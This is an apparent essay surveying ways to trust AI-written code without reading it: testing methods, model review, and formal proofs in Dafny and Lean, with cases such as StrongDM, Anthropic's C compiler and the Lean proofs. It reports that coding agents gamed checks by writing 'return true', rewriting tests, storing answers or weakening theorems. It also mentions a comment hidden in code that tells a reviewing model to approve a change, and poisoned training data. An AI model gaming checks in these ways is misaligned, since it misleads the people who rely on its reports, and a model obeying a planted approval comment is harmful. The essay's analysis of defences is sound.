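A good decompiler would turn the faulty bytes into something like `return a > 50;`, which is accurate but lacks the original names. A model asked to tidy this up might work out from the rest of the program that it concerns delivery and, knowing that shops usually say "50 or more", write `total >= 50`. This version would look sensible but would no longer match the program. A reviewer would approve it while customers with orders of exactly 50 euros went on paying for delivery.

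Compiling the restored code and comparing its bytes with the original binary would catch this mistake, because the fifth byte would differ. In a large program, however, a mismatch is weak evidence of an error, because machine code can produce the same behaviour in many ways. Someone would have to run both versions on the same inputs, which might not include 50, or prove that the two are equivalent. It would be more reliable to discard the original binary and run the compiled version of the restored code. People would then be reading the source of what runs, but the company would be back to keeping source code.

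Making code readable only when someone needs to read it is still reasonable for a small program that does little harm when it fails, since most such programs will never need a reader. It works less well after an accident, because the company being sued would produce the explanation of the code, and the injured person would have good reason to ask how that explanation was checked against the program's bytes.

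A decompiler can't recover the reason for a rule. The bytes may contain the number 50, but they don't show whether a manager chose it, a contract required it or the model made it up. Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that the reason for a change was the hardest thing to understand in a review, even with the source code available and the author nearby. A company can save the request that led to each change, but it has to start before anyone needs to know the reason.

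## The case for tests and automated review instead of reading

In C, the faulty delivery rule differs from the correct one by a single character, which a reader can easily overlook. An order of exactly 50 euros exposes the fault at once. Some programmers and researchers conclude from cases like this that a program's behaviour is better evidence than its text, and that people should stop reading most code. They would rely instead on several kinds of test and on models that read the code.

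### Monperrus's argument

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for this view at length. Monperrus, who works at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, first claims that agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost than people:

- People mostly notice defects on the surface, while an agent can trace data through the whole program and compare a change with every test.
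- Automatic tools already enforce rules about layout, and agents can extend this to names and documentation.
- Agents can work through the known types of security weakness one by one, which a busy developer rarely does.
- To spread knowledge, an agent can write an explanation of each change as it goes in.

Monperrus also includes a team's awareness of its changing code among the goals, but doesn't argue separately that agents can provide it. He accepts that teams may lose informal conversations, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

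His second claim is that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. He argues that human review gives no real assurance, because reviewers approve plausible code that has passed its tests, much as Spinellis fears. It also doesn't scale. Developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and agents multiply the number of changes to review. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

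Monperrus adds that as agents find more defects, fewer are left that only a person would catch, while human review still costs the same. He therefore wants an independent agent to review each change and refer it to a person when its confidence is low. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

The claim that human review is failing has better support than the claim that agents can replace it. Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer after agents arrived fits the point about scale. Monperrus relies on other people's studies for evidence of what agents can do. One is SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports, on which the best systems went from solving 1.7% to more than 70% by late 2025. But SWE-bench measures whether agents can fix reported bugs, while reviewers also have to notice bugs nobody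 has reported. The studies of AI reviewers that he cites mostly date from 2022 and 2023, so they probably understate what current models can do. He also calls agent reviews deterministic, which is wrong for models as people normally run them.

In his conclusion, Monperrus also reserves for people any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This exception could be very large, and a team can't tell in advance which changes fall under it, because nobody can list all the requirements that were never written down.

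### Programmers who have stopped reading

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a book that persuaded many programmers to make their code readable. On 23 July 2026 he announced that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote, because this was the only way to benefit from their productivity. Instead, as Seemann quotes him, he surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints", including measurements of code quality and several kinds of test.

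The agents improved so much while Martin was building the constraints that by September he thought he might need hardly any, according to a post Fowler quotes in *Fragments* (2026). He didn't say that he had gone back to reading the code, so this took him further from traditional practice. Fowler calls Martin's posts "frustratingly light on detail", and without a record of the faults that got through, they are weak evidence for either position.

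In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) describes having an agent write tests from the specification in ordinary language before any code exists, with as many unusual cases as it can find. The agent later turns these tests into a script that queries the finished application without calling a model, so no model can invent a passing result. Bouchery still has his agents keep the code readable in case someone needs to read it. The weak point is that the tests and the code come from the same specification, so a gap in it can affect both.

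Osmani says that how soon a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check code nobody has read, and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. A shop's book recommendations are hard to check, because nobody can say exactly what a good one is, but the shop can withdraw bad ones in minutes. A formula for insulin doses may be easy to check, but nobody can undo an overdose. Martin's argument from productivity leaves out the difficulty of undoing failures. Osmani expects every industry to stop reading most of its code eventually, but he still wants a person to be responsible for the decision to release each change.

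### Five ways to test one small function

Suppose a shop gives customers a discount of 1% for each past order, but never less than 5% or more than 30%. An agent writes a function to keep the number within these limits:

```python
def clamp(x, low, high):
    if x < low:
        return low
    if x > high:
        return low
    return x
```

The fifth line should be `return high`, because a customer with 40 past orders currently gets 5% off instead of 30%. The agent also wrote two tests, and both pass. They check that 12 orders give 12% off and that 2 orders give 5% off.

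A property test needs a rule that holds for every input. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* describes some common types, such as a condition that always stays true, or an action that has the same effect whether a program performs it once or twice. A programmer might try three rules for `clamp`:

- the result is always between 5 and 30;
- applying the function a second time changes nothing;
- a larger input never gives a smaller result.

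The faulty function satisfies the first two rules, because it returns 5 for every large input and 5 is within the limits, but it breaks the rule about larger inputs. A tool such as Hypothesis generates pairs of numbers, runs the function on both and compares the results. When it finds a violation, it searches for a simpler one. Here it would end up with 6 and 31, for which the function returns 6 and 5.

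Property testing catches only the errors that violate the properties being tested. *The Specification Spectrum*, a paper from Imperial College London, gives an example for a sorting function that checks whether the output is in order but not whether every item is still there. In a keynote talk, Miryung Kim, a computer scientist at UCLA, outlined a plan to collect properties that recur across programs and turn them into templates, so that programmers wouldn't have to think of every property themselves (Kim 2026).

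Differential testing replaces the properties with a trusted program. For `clamp`, that program can be the Python expression `sorted([x, low, high])[1]`, because the right answer is the middle of the three numbers. On random inputs such as 40, 5 and 30, the trusted program returns 30 and the agent's version returns 5.

Even a correct `clamp` would sometimes return a different value from this reference. If someone swaps the limits by mistake and clamps 10 between 30 and 5, `clamp` returns 30 and the reference returns 10. The shop never specified what should happen in that case, so a person has to decide.

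A fuzzer feeds a program random or malformed input and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it to reach more. Fuzzing would miss the wrong discount, since returning 5 doesn't crash anything. But it would show that `clamp("ten", 5, 30)` stops with an error, which matters if a stranger can type that value into a web form. Fuzzing is most useful for programs that read files or messages from outsiders, because some crashes point to weaknesses attackers can exploit. In the talk, Kim recommends shifting from fuzzing to property-based testing, which can also find wrong answers.

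Mutation testing checks the tests. Suppose someone has corrected the fifth line and wants to know whether the agent's two tests would notice if a fault like it came back. As choutos explains in *stop reading ai generated code*, a tool makes one small change to the program, runs the tests, and repeats this with other changes. Programmers call each altered copy a mutant, and a test catches a mutant by failing. The mutation score is

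mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants made.

The table shows five mutants of the corrected function, first with the agent's two tests and then with a third, which checks that 40 orders give 30%.

| Change to the corrected function | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|
| `x < low` becomes `x > low` | Caught | Caught |
| `return low` becomes `return high` | Caught | Caught |
| `x > high` becomes `x < high` | Caught | Caught |
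| `return high` becomes `return low` | Missed | Caught |
| `x < low` becomes `x <= low` | Missed | Missed |

The third test raises the score from 3/5 (60%) to 4/5 (80%), and the mutant it catches is the agent's original mistake. No test can catch the last mutant, because it behaves exactly like the correct function. When `x` equals `low`, returning either gives the same number. A team therefore can't simply insist on a score of 100%.

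choutos suggests that if the tests catch every mutant, any code that passes them must do exactly what they describe and nothing more. This goes too far. A program that stored only the three answers in the tests (12 for 12, 5 for 2 and 30 for 40) would pass all of them and fail for almost every other customer. Mutants are small variations on one program, and an agent can write a completely different one.

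An agent that can see the tests may write a program that only stores the expected answers, which is why teams hide some of the tests. A team writes scenarios, such as "a customer with 35 past orders buys a 20-euro book and pays 14 euros", and keeps them where the coding agent can't read them. The agent works from the specification, and a separate process runs the scenarios on the result. A program with three stored answers has none for 35 orders, so it fails. The protection wears off if the agent gets a detailed report after each attempt, because it can gradually work out the hidden cases.

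Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge rate tests and fuzzing as highly reliable only for the paths they exercise. As the tools that write code become less reliable, the notes recommend relying more on type systems and proof.

### Projects that are unusually easy to check

In March 2026 the programmer Peter Lavigne tried to show that AI-written code was correct without reading it. His methods included mutation testing and a check for side effects, according to *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026). A side effect is anything a function does besides returning a result, such as deleting a file. Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026) quotes his conclusion that he must always verify such code but doesn't always have to review it.

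The program was FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that counts upwards and replaces multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". One commenter in the Hacker News thread *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* called the choice "extremely misleading", because real software also has to run fast enough and allow for later changes. The experiment usefully demonstrates how to combine the methods, but it gives hardly any evidence about larger programs.

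Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes a harder case, with thousands of active installations. His AI assistant Netclaw runs commands on a user's computer and asks permission unless a command matches a pattern the user has already approved. A program called ShellSyntaxTree breaks each command into its parts so Netclaw can compare them with those patterns. If it breaks up a command incorrectly, Netclaw may run something the user never approved. Stannard rarely reads ShellSyntaxTree's code, and when he wrote the piece, an agent had been working on it unattended for about two and a half days.

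He relies on thousands of commands that he collected from Netclaw installations, and similar ones made up for Windows. After each change, the program must process the whole collection again, which takes less than a minute. When a fault turns up in use, he adds the command to the collection. The program does not analyse commands that are too complex.

Stannard gives three conditions for relying on tests and automated review instead of reading code: a narrow task, checks that take little effort, and quick feedback from use. He thinks most software fails to meet them, and that people should still read most AI-written code. His evidence is good for everyday commands, but these are a poor sample of what an attacker would write to get past the approval step. Fuzzing and a collection of deceptive commands would better test resistance to such attacks.

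Anthropic's C compiler is a much larger program with an even better check. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, had 16 agents write it from scratch. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because an agent with a flawed check "will solve the wrong problem".

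The tests worked well until the agents tried to compile the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with differential testing against GCC, an established compiler:

1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly.
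3. If the kernel failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault.

Each agent could then work on a different bug. The finished compiler built a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still used GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and new features often broke old ones. Newer models may well avoid some of these problems.

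Modular, a company that makes programming tools for AI, reviewed the compiler's code and found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests. It concluded that the compiler wouldn't handle other programs well. This is a milder form of storing the answers, and it happened even though the tests were among the best available for any kind of software. C has an exact definition, decades of test suites and several trusted compilers, whereas a new hotel booking system has none of these. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, was uneasy about the result and worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

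### Whole products without human review

StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' computer systems, has gone furthest in banning people from reading code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the rules of the company's three-person AI team, which McCarthy co-founded in July 2025. People must not write or review code, and a team that spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens has "room for improvement".

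The team's agents soon learned to cheat. Given a narrow test, an agent might write `return true`, which passes and does nothing useful. Agents could also rewrite a test to match their code. McCarthy's team responded with scenarios, often stored away from the code. The idea came from Cem Kaner's work on scenario testing in 2003, according to jmason.ie (2026). Since much of StrongDM's software itself uses models and doesn't always behave the same way, the team replaced pass and fail with a fraction:

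satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs of all scenarios.

A model judges the runs. To make thousands of runs an hour, the team built copies that imitate the behavior of six outside services, including Slack and the login service Okta. With these copies, the team can simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

Hiding the scenarios is a sensible way to guard against cheating, but an average is a poor measure for a security product because it doesn't show how serious the failures are. If satisfaction is 99%, the other 1% could be slow responses, or it could include letting in a dismissed employee. The copies of outside services can also be wrong. If the copy of Okta accepts an expired login that the real service rejects, StrongDM's software can pass every scenario and still fail for customers. McCarthy gives no figures for faults in use.

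Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no human reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the replica, which makes it hard to trace responsibility for a fault. The objection is a little too strong, since StrongDM says people still define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle.

*What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Accidentally in Code, 2026) reports that the team went from merging 31 changes a month to merging 931 between April and November 2026. Urgent fixes to the live product peaked at eight in August, when it launched, and seven of those were for defects. In November there were four, one of them for a defect.

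Each bug fix must pass a small mutation test in which the agent removes the fix, shows that a particular test now fails, and restores the fix. Other agents review the change, and it must pass thousands of tests, including dozens of rules written after earlier bugs or near misses. People still approve database changes and visual changes to pages, and after each release someone signs in and clicks through the product.

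This evidence is encouraging because two people couldn't carefully read roughly 31 changes a day. However, the count of urgent fixes includes only faults that someone noticed and that couldn't wait for the next release. The team also spends more on running its checks than on AI, so Osmani's first cost is substantial even here.

### Review by a second model

A reviewing agent receives a change, usually with the request behind it and access to the rest of the code. It looks for faults, may run tests, and writes comments for the coding agent or a person. Osmani writes that an automated reviewer examines nearly every change at Anthropic. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That last figure doesn't count missed faults, and busy engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking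 it. Only a person can approve a change. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a product of this kind for GitHub in November 2026.

Even the model that wrote the code can be useful as a reviewer, because it starts afresh and can focus on finding faults. But Monperrus warns that a model family may miss the same faults when reviewing code as when writing it. A model that has learned an unsafe way of storing passwords from thousands of old programs may use it, then fail to flag it in review.

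A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses one fault in five. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one in 25. If they always miss the same faults, the pair still misses one in five.

A model from another company is likely to fall somewhere in between. Its developers chose different training data and corrected different errors, so it may catch the password fault. But it was also trained on much of the same public code, and it can't find a requirement missing from the request. Monperrus recommends a specialised security model and several independent reviewers, possibly built on different models, which must all agree before a change is accepted. He argues that shared blind spots are a risk but doesn't measure that risk.

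Using several models gives less protection against deliberate attacks. Someone who submits code can hide an instruction in a comment, telling any model that reads it to approve the change. Monperrus says no defence fully solves this problem, which doesn't arise with human reviewers.

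## The case for accepting only proved code

An attacker's comment in the code may lead a model to approve a change, but a proof checker ignores comments. It accepts a program only if each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, relies on this property when he proposes keeping the AI "outside the trust boundary". Nobody would have to trust or understand the writer of a program, as long as a small checker accepted a proof that the program meets its specification.

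De Moura doubts that code review and testing can replace proof. The Heartbleed bug, in software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, survived two years of code review. An attacker who poisoned a model's training data could plant weaknesses and study a company's tests to get round them. De Moura thinks a specification is a better defence, because it defines correct behaviour independently of the AI. He also wants the checker to be open source and to come from someone other than the AI's vendor, who would have a conflict of interest.

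Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that for most software, bugs have cost less than proving there were none, partly because users rather than developers pay for the bugs. He says this changes if models can write the proofs, and that he would then look at AI-written code as rarely as he looks at a compiler's output. He adds that people who carefully review AI-written code by hand don't save much time overall.

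The program and its proof may both be too long to read, but Tegmark says 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof. Finding one can take enormous effort. He compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

All three accept that people still have to decide what the program should do, and a proof is of little use if the specification is wrong or incomplete.

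### From a contract to a proof

A contract specifies what must be true when a function starts (the precondition) and what the function guarantees when it finishes (the postcondition).

Suppose a warehouse packs books into boxes and needs to know how many boxes it can fill and how many books will be left over. An agent could write this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
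method Pack(books: int, size: int) returns (boxes: int, left: int)
  requires books >= 0 && size > 0
  ensures books == boxes * size + left
  ensures 0 <= left < size
{
  boxes, left := 0, books;
  while left >= size
    invariant books == boxes * size + left && left >= 0
    decreases left
  {
    boxes, left := boxes + 1, left - size;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition. The number of books can't be negative, and a box must hold at least one. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The packed books and the leftovers must add up to the original number, and the leftovers must be too few to fill another box. For 23 books and boxes of 10, only 2 boxes with 3 books left over satisfies both `ensures` lines.

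The program fills one box at a time while enough books remain. This loop can run any number of times, so a verifier can't examine every round separately. The writer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and after every round. In this program, the invariant is that the packed books plus the remaining books equal the total. With 23 books and boxes of 10, the sums are 0 × 10 + 23, then 1 × 10 + 13, then 2 × 10 + 3.

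Dafny uses the contract and the invariant to derive conditions in ordinary arithmetic. If *b* is the number of books, *s* the size of a box, *k* the number of boxes filled so far and *r* the number of books remaining, the conditions are:

1. The invariant is true at the start: *b* = 0 × *s* + *b*, and *b* ≥ 0.
2. Each round keeps it true: if *b* = *ks* + *r* and *r* ≥ *s*, then *b* = (*k* + 1)*s* + (*r* − *s*), and *r* − *s* ≥ 0.
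3. It gives the postcondition at the end: if *b* = *ks* + *r*, *r* ≥ 0 and *r* < *s*, then *b* = *ks* + *r* and 0 ≤ *r* < *s*.
4. The loop stops: each round makes *r* smaller, and *r* never falls below zero.

If all four hold, the program meets its contract for every input. The fourth depends on the precondition, because a box of size 0 would use up no books, so the loop would run forever.

Suppose the agent had written `left > size` in the loop. With 20 books and boxes of 10, the program would stop at one box with ten books left over. The third condition would then require a proof that *r* < *s* given only *r* ≤ *s*. No such proof exists, because *r* and *s* could be equal, so Dafny would reject the program even if nobody had thought to test an exact multiple of the box size.

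A proof of the second condition is a chain of small steps:

(*k* + 1)*s* + (*r* − *s*) = *ks* + *s* + *r* − *s* = *ks* + *r* = *b*.

The first step multiplies out the bracket, the second cancels *s*, and the third uses the invariant. A proof checker confirms that a rule allows each step, regardless of why the writer chose it. This is why Kleppmann isn't worried that models make things up. If a model invents a step that no rule allows, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

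A model can still cheat by changing what it has to prove. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to do this. A model can replace the postcondition with `true`, which every program satisfies, or add a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. The researchers blocked both by searching the model's output for such tricks and not letting the model edit the specification. De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" holds only with precautions like these.

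### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny passes its conditions to an automatic solver, usually Z3, which Edmondson's language AILANG also uses. The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If it shows that none exists, the condition holds. When this works, it requires no human effort. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Amazon's cloud business runs such a solver a billion times a day to check who can access its customers' stored data.

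Solvers are automatic because they work in a restricted logic, but they still often need help. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists loop invariants and `decreases` clauses among the hints that users must write, and most developers have never learned the logic behind them.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle can express almost any mathematics, but someone has to construct the proof. The assistant shows what remains to be proved after each step, and a small program at its core, called the kernel, checks the finished proof. The Galois article calls the main method "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students" because the work used to be so tedious.

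De Moura prefers proof assistants for AI. A solver that returns only pass or fail gives an agent little to learn from, and an update to the solver can break a working proof. Dafny's users also have to trust the solver, a large and complicated program. Lean's kernel has only a few thousand lines, and other people have written their own versions to cross-check it. De Moura has an interest in promoting Lean, and in 2025 models did far better with Dafny. But the argument about trust is sound, and it matters most when the code's writer might be trying to exploit a fault in the checker.

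### Proving that a fast program matches a readable one

De Moura points out that a specification can be a slow program instead of a contract, if the program is simple enough to be obviously correct. An AI system then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result.

Compiler researchers call this approach translation validation. It checks each translation separately, whatever produced it. Leroy's team instead wrote a single proof that the CompCert compiler translates every program correctly.

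Suppose a readable program halves a whole number with `x / 2`, and a model replaces the division with an arithmetic shift, which is faster on most processors. The shift moves every bit one place to the right and fills the empty place with a copy of the leftmost bit, which shows whether the number is negative. In eight bits, −3 is `11111101`, and the shift turns it into `11111110`, which is −2. But `-3 / 2` in C is −1, because division drops the fraction.

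| x | Division by 2 | Arithmetic shift | Shift after adding 1 to negative numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The validator uses a solver to search for a number on which the two versions differ. The solver finds one, such as −3, so the validator rejects the swap. If the model adds 1 to negative numbers before shifting, the solver can show that no such number exists, and the validator accepts the new version. A computer could also try all 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers in this case, but trying every input isn't feasible for functions with much larger inputs.

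Programs with loops are harder to validate because the proof needs an invariant that connects the original and optimised versions. A validator may reject a correct optimisation because it can't prove it. This leaves the program slower but doesn't introduce an error.

This method could satisfy much of what both Musk and Seemann want. The processor runs a fast program that nobody reads, while people read a simpler one that provably behaves the same way. The method also reduces the work of writing specifications. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that for tasks such as translating programs, people need to define how to generate a specification only once, however many programs they translate. But any mistake in the simpler program will also be in the fast one.

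De Moura describes a first attempt with real software. Kim Morrison, at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, as readable Lean code. Claude then proved that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gigabyte returns the original. The proof doesn't show that the library saves any space, because functions that left the data unchanged would also meet this condition. When de Moura wrote, a faster version and the proof that it is equivalent to the readable one were still in progress.

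A proof can also cover a binary directly, without source code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86, the type of processor in most servers. The proof covers everything the program does on Linux, including the code it takes from the standard C library. Because the proof is about the program's bytes, the compiler does not have to be trusted, and the same approach would work for machine code that an AI model wrote directly. The proof weakens Seemann's objection that a binary loses the protection of a compiler's checks. But it needs an exact model of the processor, and Leip notes that x86 is notably harder to model than simpler designs.

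### How well AI systems write proofs

The usual example of how much work proving code correct used to take is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers proved correct in 2009. According to Kleppmann, verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code.

In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested how much of this work models could take over. They use "vericoding" to mean giving a model a formal specification and having it write both the program and the proof. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). Each of nine models usually had five attempts at a task, with the checker's error messages to help.

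| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

People usually quote the last column, which counts a task as solved if any of the models solved it. The gap between Dafny and Lean is partly due to how much of the proving Dafny's solver does. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. In addition, their setup showed a model the state of its proof only five times, while a person working in Lean sees it constantly.

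CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks in Lean, starts from an English description. A model has to do four things:

1. write a formal specification;
2. prove it equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote and that the model didn't see while writing its own;
3. write the program;
4. prove that the program meets the reference.

In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, May 2026) reported that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59. Part of the improvement came from better tools and from allowing more than the original ten minutes per task.

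Sosso and colleagues also found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. A common mistake was writing "the list is not empty *and* the result is its largest item" instead of "*if* the list is not empty, *then* the result is its largest item". No program can satisfy the first version when the list is empty. On the 78 tasks that had a sound reference and no other defect, the best agent proved 72 programs correct, or 92%. When agents worked from their own specifications, the best succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible tasks, or 96%. The 92% figure is more reliable, because for the 96% figure the agents themselves judged whether a specification was a fair reading of the English.

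By October 2026, agents were solving nearly every task in some sets of this kind. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 99 of 100 software-verification tasks at a low effort setting and all 100 at a high one. Larger projects are now more informative, because such sets no longer distinguish the best agents and CLEVER's tasks are single functions.

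*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a medium-sized proof, 7,800 lines long, that one stage of a compiler is correct. Claude Code wrote it in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken an expert several months by hand. The expert chose what to prove next and explained the reasoning when the agent got stuck, but wrote none of the proof. Models still made mistakes, and sometimes quietly weakened a theorem to make it easier to prove. Even so, this was a big advance on 2025, when the Galois article reported that using Claude had probably taken longer than working by hand.

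The new ability has attracted much attention. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, mentions a sharp rise in web searches for the subject. Gavran also mentions Signal Shot, an effort involving Tegmark's group to verify the messaging app Signal from end to end. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks Kleppmann's prediction has already come true. Keles points mainly to new companies and prominent developers talking about proofs, which is weaker evidence than figures for the share of new software that comes with proofs.

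### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

The largest result so far for ordinary software appeared in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing widely used open-source software.

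EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the library being tested. The proofs guarantee that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). This holds for a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a simpler design than the processors in most servers.

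No amount of fuzzing could establish this, and Claude also found bugs along the way that had gone unnoticed for years. But the proofs don't show that the libraries give the right answers. The faulty `clamp` function, which miscalculated discounts, would satisfy this kind of guarantee. The proofs also don't cover an application that uses a library in a way that none of the 239 entry points does.

Anthropic contrasts the project with the years of expert effort that proofs used to require, and seL4 is the natural comparison. Claude's proofs cover far more software, but each establishes much less, showing only that the code avoids certain failures. The seL4 proof also shows that the code does what its specification requires. The comparison is therefore good evidence that proofs now take less effort, but it doesn't show how long Claude would need to produce a proof like seL4's.

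The proofs were too long for anyone to have read. Smith (2026) gives their length as 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, and Keles puts it at a billion.

### Two mathematical proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have gone furthest in accepting machine output that nobody has read. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

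In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced a complete proof in Lean. Dozens of Claude agents had translated a simplified version of Wiles's argument in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The result has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Three checks took the place of reading it:

- Lean verified every step.
- The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. An agent that could add its own might simply declare Fermat's theorem to be true.
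- A comparison tool confirmed that the theorem is the one stated in Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. This rules out a proof of some easier statement with the same name.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, agreed that the proof had "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

People already had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that they could follow. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more demanding case because the argument was new. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

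People had to read only a short part, Mathlib's statement about the zeta function ζ. It amounts to the claim that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Experts in Lean and number theory had already checked this definition carefully, according to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.

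*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several checkers by different programmers accepted the whole proof. One, written in Rust, took 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. No checker rejected any part of the proof, though an older version of con-leche stopped without a verdict because it didn't support a feature the proof used.

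The Lean community also guarded against attacks. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, so a malicious file might interfere with the check. The checkers therefore worked on an export, a file of about 62 GB containing the proof but nothing that can run. There is also a proof, assuming standard set theory, that Con-leche can't accept a false theorem.

These precautions would work equally well for a proof about software, and they make a strong case that people can rely on a proof without reading it or trusting its author. But few programs have a one-line specification that experts agreed on years earlier. Mathematicians also want more from a proof than certainty. Anthropic doesn't think a machine-checked proof should replace an explanation that people can understand, and the Lean community is looking forward to explaining the new ideas in Alpöge's proof.

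## What is saved when a recurring task is turned into shared code

Companies that run unread code mostly want to save time and money, and one way to do this is to stop paying a model to repeat the same work. An agent that does the same job every week normally works out the steps from scratch each time, and the company pays for all those tokens again. Saving the steps as code avoids most of this cost, and other agents may be able to use the code too.

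### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent spends *c* each time it does a task without a routine. Writing a routine costs *W*, and each run of it costs *r*, which may include a short model call to pick the details out of a request. After *n* uses, the agent alone has cost *nc* and the routine has cost *W* + *nr*. The routine is cheaper if

*W* + *nr* < *nc*, which means *n* > *W* ÷ (*c* − *r*).

In words, a routine pays once the number of uses exceeds its writing cost divided by the saving per use.

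*Compiled AI* (2026) gives figures for a simple case. A model used 9,600 tokens to write a program that then ran without a model, while asking the model directly took 552 tokens each time. Since 9,600 ÷ 552 is about 17.4, the program takes fewer tokens in total from the 18th use. Over 1,000 uses, direct requests would take 552,000 tokens, 57 times as many as the program.

Routines for agents that work through several apps can cost much more to write. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) studied everyday requests such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others. An agent read the records of successful runs and turned them into a workflow that calls a model only for steps that need judgement, such as deciding which alarm the user means. The workflows handled every new request in the test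 at 1/98 of the agent's cost, and the savings covered the cost of writing them after 31 to 50 uses.

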